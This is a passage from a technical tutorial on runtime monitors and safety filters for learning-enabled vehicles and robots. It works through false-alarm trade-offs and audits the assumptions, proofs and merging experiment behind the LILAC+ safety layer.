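The bound needs examples of failure, and more runs in clear weather don't improve it. The last term is zero if the environments have the same distribution and the designer records the data with the same controller, using a supervisor that knows the true errors. Sinha and colleagues write that otherwise nobody can bound this term tightly without further assumptions. Calibration in rain therefore provides little information about how the monitor will perform in fog.

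#### Tests with a drone and a taxiing aircraft

In one simulation, a drone lost its vision during a landing. The new controller flew it away safely, while a controller that assumed reliable vision crashed it. In another, the drone had to cross a road and could land on either side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure crash-landed on the road. The new controller waited to cross until it had found a plan that kept a safe landing within reach. Both simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested the planning but not the monitor itself.

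Sinha and colleagues tested the detector mainly on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 m of the runway's centre line. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The rate of missed failures stayed below the bound at every setting, and the detector raised almost no false alarms even with a bound of 5%. With a bound of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the fallback took over would otherwise have ended in failure.

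These results are good evidence for the method in weather like that of the calibration runs. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which is safe at any time on a runway. After an alarm, the method never returns control to the normal controller, so a single false alarm ends the task.

### Missed failures and needless interventions

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer failures but interrupts more good runs. Suppose a monitor measures the available braking in 1,000 runs, of which 50 are on roads that allow 5 m/s² and 950 on roads that allow 8 m/s². Each measurement takes 0.25 s and has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The monitor raises an alarm if the result, or the average of several results, is below a threshold:

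| Measurements | Threshold | Failures missed | Needless alarms | Distance travelled at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 m/s² | 8 | 22 | 5 m |
| 1 | 6.5 m/s² | 3 | 63 | 5 m |
| 1 | 7 m/s² | 1 | 151 | 5 m |
| 4 | 6.5 m/s² | 0.07 | 1.3 | 20 m |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Taking more measurements reduces both, but leaves the car less distance to brake.

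False alarms accumulate over a run, just as small failure probabilities do. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), which monitors scores like those in the previous section, therefore limits the false-alarm rate over all checks together.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the intervention achieves. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a scripted recovery movement for two robot policies on simulated manipulation tasks. They saved the simulator's state throughout each run and restarted it from the saved points more than 128,000 times, with and without the movement. In one setting, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which continuing without the movement had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. The number rose to 34 when the movement was also an option. In some other settings, the movement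 made recovery less likely. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on the fallback as well as the monitor.

They also calculated when it pays to stop a failing run and start again. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure immediately could afford to interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of the successful runs. A real monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 5% cost more than never intervening. In simplified form, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

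$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot d \cdot \frac{\text{saving per detected failure}}{\text{cost per false alarm}},$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail and $d$ the share of failures that the monitor detects. With $p = 5\%$, $d = 90\%$ and a saving half as large as the cost of a false alarm, the limit is 2.4%. The failures in these experiments were robots that ran out of time, so stopping early saved little. If detecting a failure prevents a crash that costs 1,000 times as much as a needless stop, the formula gives a value far above 100%, and even very frequent false alarms are worthwhile.

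### Which assumptions a monitor can check

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, observe that some proved properties are impossible to monitor because they depend on hidden states or future behaviour, or take too long to evaluate. They also stress that a threshold calibrated in tests is empirical evidence and does not become a formal guarantee when a monitor uses it. The usual assumptions differ in when a failure becomes visible:

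| Assumption | What reveals a failure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data are recent | The age of the last reading | Almost at once |
| A safe action exists | No action passes the filter | At once, but perhaps too late |
| The context estimate is accurate | Wrong predictions of the next state | After an action whose effect depends on the error |
| Sensor errors stay within their bound | Disagreement with another sensor or the model | Only if the other source doesn't share the fault |
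| Conditions change slowly enough | The change itself | Not before it happens |

An empty safe action set is easy to detect, but it may appear long after the car's last chance to stop, as with the filter that used only the gap. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends also watching for gradual signs of trouble, such as a filter intervening more and more often. For each monitored assumption, it calls for the designer to specify the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event.

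An error in the context can go undetected as long as the car brakes gently. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for cases in which two contexts produce nearly the same sensor readings. Suppose the probability of any pattern of readings differs by at most 5 percentage points between dry asphalt and thin ice. At 20 m/s and 30 m from an obstacle, holding speed for one more step is safe on the dry road but not on ice. If the check must permit this on ice at most 1% of the time, it can permit it on the dry road at most 6% of the time, because its decision depends only on the readings.

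The designer still has to assume a limit on how bad conditions can become before the fallback finishes. If the road can turn to ice at any moment and the monitor needs one second to notice, a car at 20 m/s must keep a gap of $20 + 133 = 153$ m. A car that can see only 60 m ahead has to drive at 12 m/s (43 km/h) or less.

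## Auditing a published guarantee from its assumptions to its experiments

LILAC+ is the safety layer of the merging controller from the earlier examples. Tomashevskiy published it in May 2026 for reinforcement learning in changing environments, with five assumptions, a short safety argument and a simulated driving experiment. It infers and forecasts the context, turns a budget into a per-step limit and has a fallback, so checking its guarantee uses most of the steps described so far.

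Tomashevskiy warns readers that the safety arguments are conditional and lists ways they can fail, including wrong forecasts, abrupt changes, an invalid split of the budget and the lack of a usable fallback. A reader still has to check whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions and whether the experiment tested those assumptions.

### How LILAC+ decides which actions are safe

At each step, LILAC+ detects the current context, which consists of the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the level of sensor noise. It also forecasts the context for the next $H$ steps. From these it builds three constraints, each a function $g_t(s,a)$ that is zero or negative if the action passes:

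- The context-based constraint $g_t^{\text{CB}}$ limits the gap to the car in front, the time to collision, the gap for merging and the closing speed. The limits change with the current and predicted context.
- The adaptation-speed constraint $g_t^{\text{AS}}$ tightens these limits when the context is about to change faster than the controller can adapt.
- The budget-driven constraint $g_t^{\text{SH}}$ requires the action's estimated cost to stay within the threshold $\tau_t$.

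An action is in the safe action set if it satisfies all three constraints. LILAC+ checks this with a single number, $h_t$, the largest of the three constraint values. The action passes if $h_t \le 0$.

#### The adaptation-speed ratio

To get the ratio $\rho_t$, LILAC+ takes the speed of adaptation that the forecast calls for, $v_t^{\text{req}}$, and divides it by the speed the controller can achieve, $v_t^{\text{cap}}$. A small constant added to the divisor prevents division by zero. If the forecast calls for a speed of 0.3 and the controller can manage 0.2, the ratio is about 1.5 and the limits tighten. To estimate $v_t^{\text{cap}}$, LILAC+ takes the largest recent context discrepancy from which it returned to permitted actions without using the fallback. If it has no such evidence, it uses a cautious default.

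The ratio can reflect a change only if the forecast includes it. LILAC+ forecasts the context from past transitions and favours the current context unless recent observations suggest a change. If traffic becomes dense without warning, the forecast still predicts light traffic, $v_t^{\text{req}}$ stays low and the limits don't tighten. Tomashevskiy describes this constraint as a conservative response and claims no guarantee for it under arbitrary change.

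#### Allocating the budget

The threshold $\tau_t$ depends on the remaining budget $B_t$, the current and predicted contexts and the ratio $\rho_t$. Two quantities tighten it. The predicted risk $R_t$ rises with density, aggressiveness and sensor noise, and the factor $\max(0, \rho_t - 1)$ has an effect only when the ratio exceeds 1. A simple allocation with these properties would be

$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{N_t} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + R_t + \max(0, \rho_t - 1)},$$

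where $N_t$ is the number of steps that share the budget. With 6 units left for 60 steps, $R_t = 0.5$ and $\rho_t = 1.5$, the threshold is 0.05, half of an equal share.

### Which step of the argument uses which assumption

The five assumptions play very different roles:

| Assumption | What it requires | Where the argument uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Context accuracy | Detected and predicted contexts are "sufficiently accurate" | To get from estimated cost to real cost, but without a stated error |
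| Valid constraints | The constraints correctly encode the safety specification | To get from "passes the check" to "is safe" |
| Valid budget projection | The threshold is a valid allocation of the remaining budget | To limit the total cost, but without a definition |
| Feasible enforcement | The safe action set is not empty, or a feasible fallback is available | To choose the action at each step |
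| Bounded nonstationarity | Changes are small enough for forecasts to remain informative | In no step |

#### Each action passes the check

The argument for a single step has three lines:

1. If the proposed action is in the safe action set, LILAC+ executes it. Otherwise it executes a replacement from the set.
2. The executed action therefore satisfies $h_t \le 0$.
3. Since $h_t$ is the largest of the three constraint values, none of them is positive.

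Only the first line needs assumptions, namely that the set contains an action and that the software applies the rule correctly. Tomashevskiy states the second assumption in the argument but leaves it out of the list of five.

The conclusion is correct but modest, because it holds even if the context estimate is completely wrong. If LILAC+ estimates that the road is empty, the executed action satisfies the constraints for an empty road. To conclude that the action is safe, we also need the estimate to be accurate and the constraints to be valid.

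The feasibility assumption also allows a fallback when the safe action set is empty, but the argument fails in that case. An empty set can't contain the fallback action, so line 2 is false. The fallback may still prevent a crash, but that needs a separate proof.

#### The real cost stays within the threshold

The budget argument begins with the check

$$c_{\hat\kappa_t}(s_t, a_t) \le \tau_t,$$

which concerns the cost under the estimated context. It then concludes that $c_t \le \tau_t$, where $c_t$ is the cost that the car really incurs. This follows only if

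$$c_t \le c_{\hat\kappa_t}(s_t, a_t),$$

so the estimated cost must not be too low. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and LILAC+ estimates a cost of 0.08 for light traffic. If the traffic is really dense and the action costs 0.15, the action passes the check and exceeds the threshold by 0.05. An estimate that is too high does no harm to this step, although it can rule out good actions.

LILAC+ subtracts the real cost from the budget after each step, so the earlier budget proof applies. The total cost is at most $d + \varepsilon$ if no estimate is too low by more than $\varepsilon$, every threshold is within the remaining budget, and an action passes at every step.

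#### The total stays within the budget

Tomashevskiy concludes that the check controls the total cost when $\tau_t$ is a "valid allocation" of the remaining budget. Without a definition, this could mean simply that the total stays within the budget, which would make the argument circular. The missing condition is

$$\tau_t \le B_t,$$

which is enough for the budget proof when costs are never negative.

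For the companion filter, Tomashevskiy uses the stronger condition mentioned earlier, a limit on the sum of all the thresholds. Because later thresholds depend on earlier costs, nobody can confirm that the sum stays within the limit until the run is over. The condition $\tau_t \le B_t$ needs only one comparison per step.

An allocation like the one above meets the condition. As long as $N_t$ is at least 1 and the remaining budget is not negative, $B_t/N_t$ is at most $B_t$, and the adjustments for risk and adaptation speed can only lower it. This is true whether $N_t$ counts the remaining steps or is a fixed look-ahead. A rule that doubled the share in quiet traffic would break the condition at the last step, because an equal share there is the whole remaining budget.

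#### Conditions change slowly enough

The fifth assumption contains no number, and no line of the argument would change without it. To be useful, it has to limit how wrong an old estimate can become. Suppose the cost of an action changes by at most $L$ per unit of context, the context changes by at most $\delta$ per step, and the latest accurate estimate is $k$ steps old. Then

$$c_t \le c_{\hat\kappa_t}(s_t, a_t) + Lk\delta.$$

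With $L = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $k = 5$, the filter needs a margin of 0.05. If the threshold is 0.1, the filter should accept only actions with an estimated cost of 0.05 or less. The assumption now justifies the step from estimated cost to real cost, and an engineer can test each number.

#### A safe action always exists

Nothing in the argument shows that the safe action set stays non-empty, and LILAC+'s own adaptation can empty it. Suppose the car is 25 m behind another car at the same speed, and the minimum gap is 20 m. The forecast then changes to dense traffic, and the minimum rises to 30 m. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² and the other car holds its speed, it needs 1.4 s to widen the gap to 30 m. Until then, no action satisfies the new limit.

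The designer could prevent this by raising the limit no faster than the car can open the gap, or by starting to raise it 1.4 s earlier. A proof would then have to show that the other limits still leave the car an allowed action, for instance when another car is close behind.

The companion paper states the feasibility assumption more explicitly: for every state and threshold in the run, some fallback action has a cost within the threshold. Its software chooses the available action with the lowest predicted proximity risk. This is sensible, but even the best available action may have a cost above the threshold.

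### What the merging experiment tested

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on simulated motorway merging. The main comparison used strong context changes and 30 runs from 10 random seeds:

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

LILAC+ had 67% fewer violations than the fixed constraints and earned 8% less reward. This supports the claim that adaptive limits work better than fixed ones in this simulation. However, the fixed constraints alone achieved 98% of the total reduction in violations. Tomashevskiy describes the reward as competitive, but it was 38% lower than without constraints.

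The experiment hardly tested the assumption that the context is accurate, because the detector reads the current context from the simulator and adds recent safety events. LILAC+ had to forecast changes, but it didn't have to infer current traffic conditions from sensor data. Kwon and colleagues' shield, by contrast, had to infer its hidden parameters.

The remaining violations show that at least one assumption failed in some runs, since every action would have been safe if all the assumptions had held. The cause could be an empty safe action set, a wrong forecast or a constraint that doesn't fully capture safety, and a single violation count isn't enough to tell which. Context detection errors are a less likely explanation than they would be on a real road, because the detector had the true context.

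#### Checking the reported numbers

The violation counts also need a clearer unit. Tomashevskiy defines the count as the number of time steps with a violation, which is a whole number for any single run. Averages of 1.55 and 4.76 can't come from 30 whole numbers, because the totals would be 46.5 and 142.8. Each of the 30 values is therefore probably an average over several episodes.

This affects how to read the reported standard deviation of 0.01 for LILAC+. Violations are counted in whole numbers, so if single drives average 1.55 violations, their standard deviation must be at least about 0.5. The reported 0.01 may show that the averages are stable, but not that the drives are similar. Most drives could have no violations while a few have many, or nearly every drive could have one or two. The share of drives with any violation is more informative for a guarantee that no violation will occur.

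The detailed results for the companion filter have a more serious problem. For the unfiltered policy on the merging, intersection and racetrack tasks, collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance have identical standard deviations in all four traffic conditions. Some averages also share the same digits. On the merging task, collision rates of 0.1231 and 0.1992 correspond to minimum distances of 12.31 and 19.92. Quantities on such different scales would not match like this by chance, so some entries are probably copying errors. The paper reports a large fall in the average collision rate, but that result depends on these entries and is uncertain until someone recalculates it from the raw data.

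The companion paper also has a theorem about lost reward. If the filter intervenes at a step with probability at most $\eta$, and each intervention changes that step's reward by at most $\Delta_r$, the total discounted reward changes by at most

$$\frac{\eta \Delta_r}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\eta = 5\%$, $\Delta_r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 5 units. The proof includes only the immediate effect of each intervention, but a car that brakes on the slip road may miss its gap and lose reward for many steps, even if the filter never intervenes again.

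### Tests that break one assumption at a time

An engineer can test whether an assumption matters by breaking it and keeping everything else the same, including the traffic and the starting positions. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a good model in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, a paper on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind another. They list each condition of their theorem with its status. For example, they assume the limit on the shift between calibration and operation without estimating it, but they use recorded runs to confirm that one version of the filter uses the margin the theorem requires.

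They also compared violations with failed conditions on 90,000 recorded steps per method. As the theorem predicts, every violation occurred at a step where the prediction error exceeded its limit, the executed action failed the theorem's condition, or both. Their filter had access to the simulator's true state, so they did not test errors in estimating the state.

#### Corrupting the context estimate

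For LILAC+, the engineer would leave the simulated traffic unchanged and give the filter a false context, testing both underestimates and overestimates of the density. If the argument is right, real costs should begin to exceed their thresholds when the filter underestimates the density. When it overestimates the density, costs should stay within their thresholds, but more safe action sets should be empty. The engineer can then increase the error in small steps to find where violations start to rise, and replace "sufficiently accurate" with that number.

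Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) ran this kind of test on a simulated humanoid robot in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*. They added noise to the distances the filter received, or delayed them by up to 10 steps, without moving the real obstacles. A filter that uses a simulated repulsive force to keep the robot away from obstacles became much worse with low and medium noise, but had the fewest collisions when the data was delayed. Robustness to one kind of error is therefore poor evidence of robustness to another. Ghosh and colleagues describe the results as preliminary because slow simulations limited the number of runs.

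Errors in different parts of the context also need separate tests. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) examines a filter for robots that follow verbal instructions. The filter's score for choosing among recorded actions was 0.69 or 0.64 with a 10% error in friction, depending on the direction of the error, and 0.82 with a position error of about 9 mm. For LILAC+, the engineer would corrupt the values for density, aggressiveness and sensor noise one at a time. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, which contains the forecast-constraint theorem, Tomashevskiy concedes that the experiments do not isolate which part of the context changes.

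If the filter fails the test, the designer can replace the single estimate with a conformal set, as described earlier. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies this method to a system that guides aircraft along taxiways.

#### Introducing abrupt changes

An abrupt change can cause a violation because the filter learns of it too late, or because no safe action remains even if the filter learns of it at once. Four versions of the same change can separate these causes:

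| | Filter receives the new context at once | Filter receives it one second later |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | Reference case | Effect of outdated information |
| Abrupt change | Effect of losing safe actions | Both effects together |

The total change should be the same in all four cases. The engineer should also vary when the change happens, because a car halfway through a merge has fewer options than one still on the slip road.

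The experiments of Zhou and colleagues show how a change can break a condition that looks well supported. In a test on single steps, the prediction error stayed within its limit 97% of the time, but it exceeded the limit at least once in every 500-step episode. The filter's model assumes that the car in front holds its speed. When that car brakes at 4 m/s², its speed changes by 0.4 m/s within a 0.1 s step, more than four times the limit of 0.092. Even so, 79% of the episodes were safe.

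#### Counting failures separately

The engineer should count at least the following events:

- steps at which no action passes all the constraints
- steps at which the fallback takes over, and how many of them end in a violation
- steps at which the software fails to find an action that exists
- steps at which the real cost exceeds the threshold
- runs in which the total cost exceeds the budget.

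Zhou and colleagues found that one version of their filter used its fallback at 1,224 of 90,000 steps. No action satisfied the constraints at 812 of these steps, and the numerical solver failed at the other 412. The team could tell the two cases apart because harder braking always helped in their model, so if full braking failed the check, no action could pass. The gap to the car in front was too small at 439 of the 812 steps and at none of the 412, so a better solver would not have prevented any of the gap violations at fallback steps. Ghosh and colleagues saw repeated "No Solution" messages but did not count how often no safe action existed.

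The fallback also needs its own test. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, using the fallbacks without the rest of the filter came within 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points of the full filter's result on two sets of tasks. Ranking the proposed actions without the fallbacks fell short of the full filter by 5.8 and 9.5 points. In such a case, a proof about the ranking covers only a small part of what makes the system safe.

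For each violation, the engineer can replay the run and look for the cause in this order:

1. Check whether the safe action set was empty. If so, the feasibility assumption failed.
2. Otherwise, repeat the check with the true state and context. If the executed action now fails, the estimate was wrong.
3. If the action still passes, the constraints do not capture the safety goal, or the software applied them incorrectly.

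The engineer can test the constraints by comparing an exact check with an approximate one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports zero violations in two simulated tasks with a valid filter that simulates what happens next. A filter that used a learned approximation still allowed some violations, though far fewer than the unfiltered methods.

The number of runs limits what these counts can show. If the safe action set is never empty in 30 independent runs, the true share of runs with an empty set could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. If runs with the same seed turn out alike, 10 seeds provide only about 10 independent runs, and this upper limit rises to 26%.

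### An audit table for other guarantees

An audit should begin by identifying the type of claim. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against using the unqualified label "safe" for a formal proof about a model, robustness to limited disturbances and good results on hardware alike. The reader can then go through the proof and fill in one row for each assumption, including those that the paper doesn't list. For a filter like LILAC+, the completed table could look like this:

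| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | How to discharge it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate does not understate the cost | From estimated cost to real cost | Use a set of contexts with known coverage, or add a tested error margin | Actions pass that exceed the threshold |
| The constraints capture the safety goal | From "passes the check" to "is safe" | Prove that the constraints imply the goal, and replay violations | Violations occur although every check passes |
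| The threshold never exceeds the remaining budget | When adding up the costs | Derive it from the formula and compare the two at each step | The total can exceed the budget |
| Some action passes at every step | When choosing the action | Prove that the filter keeps the machine in an invariant set, or reserve enough budget | Only a separate proof for the fallback still applies |
| Conditions change by no more than a stated amount | From the latest estimate to the end of the manoeuvre | Justify the limit physically and include it in the margin | A correct estimate becomes wrong before the machine is safe |
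| Failure probabilities stay small over the whole run | From one step to the run | Add them up, or calibrate on whole runs | A long run may be almost certain to fail |
| The fallback works when the filter needs it | When no action passes or a monitor raises an alarm | Prove or test it under the conditions that trigger it | The switch happens but does not prevent the violation |
| The software applies the rule correctly and in time | At every step | Verify the code and measure its worst delay | The machine can execute an action that the filter should have rejected |
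| The experiment runs the algorithm in the theorem | From the proof to the test results | Compare recorded actions and margins with the theorem's conditions | The results support a different algorithm |
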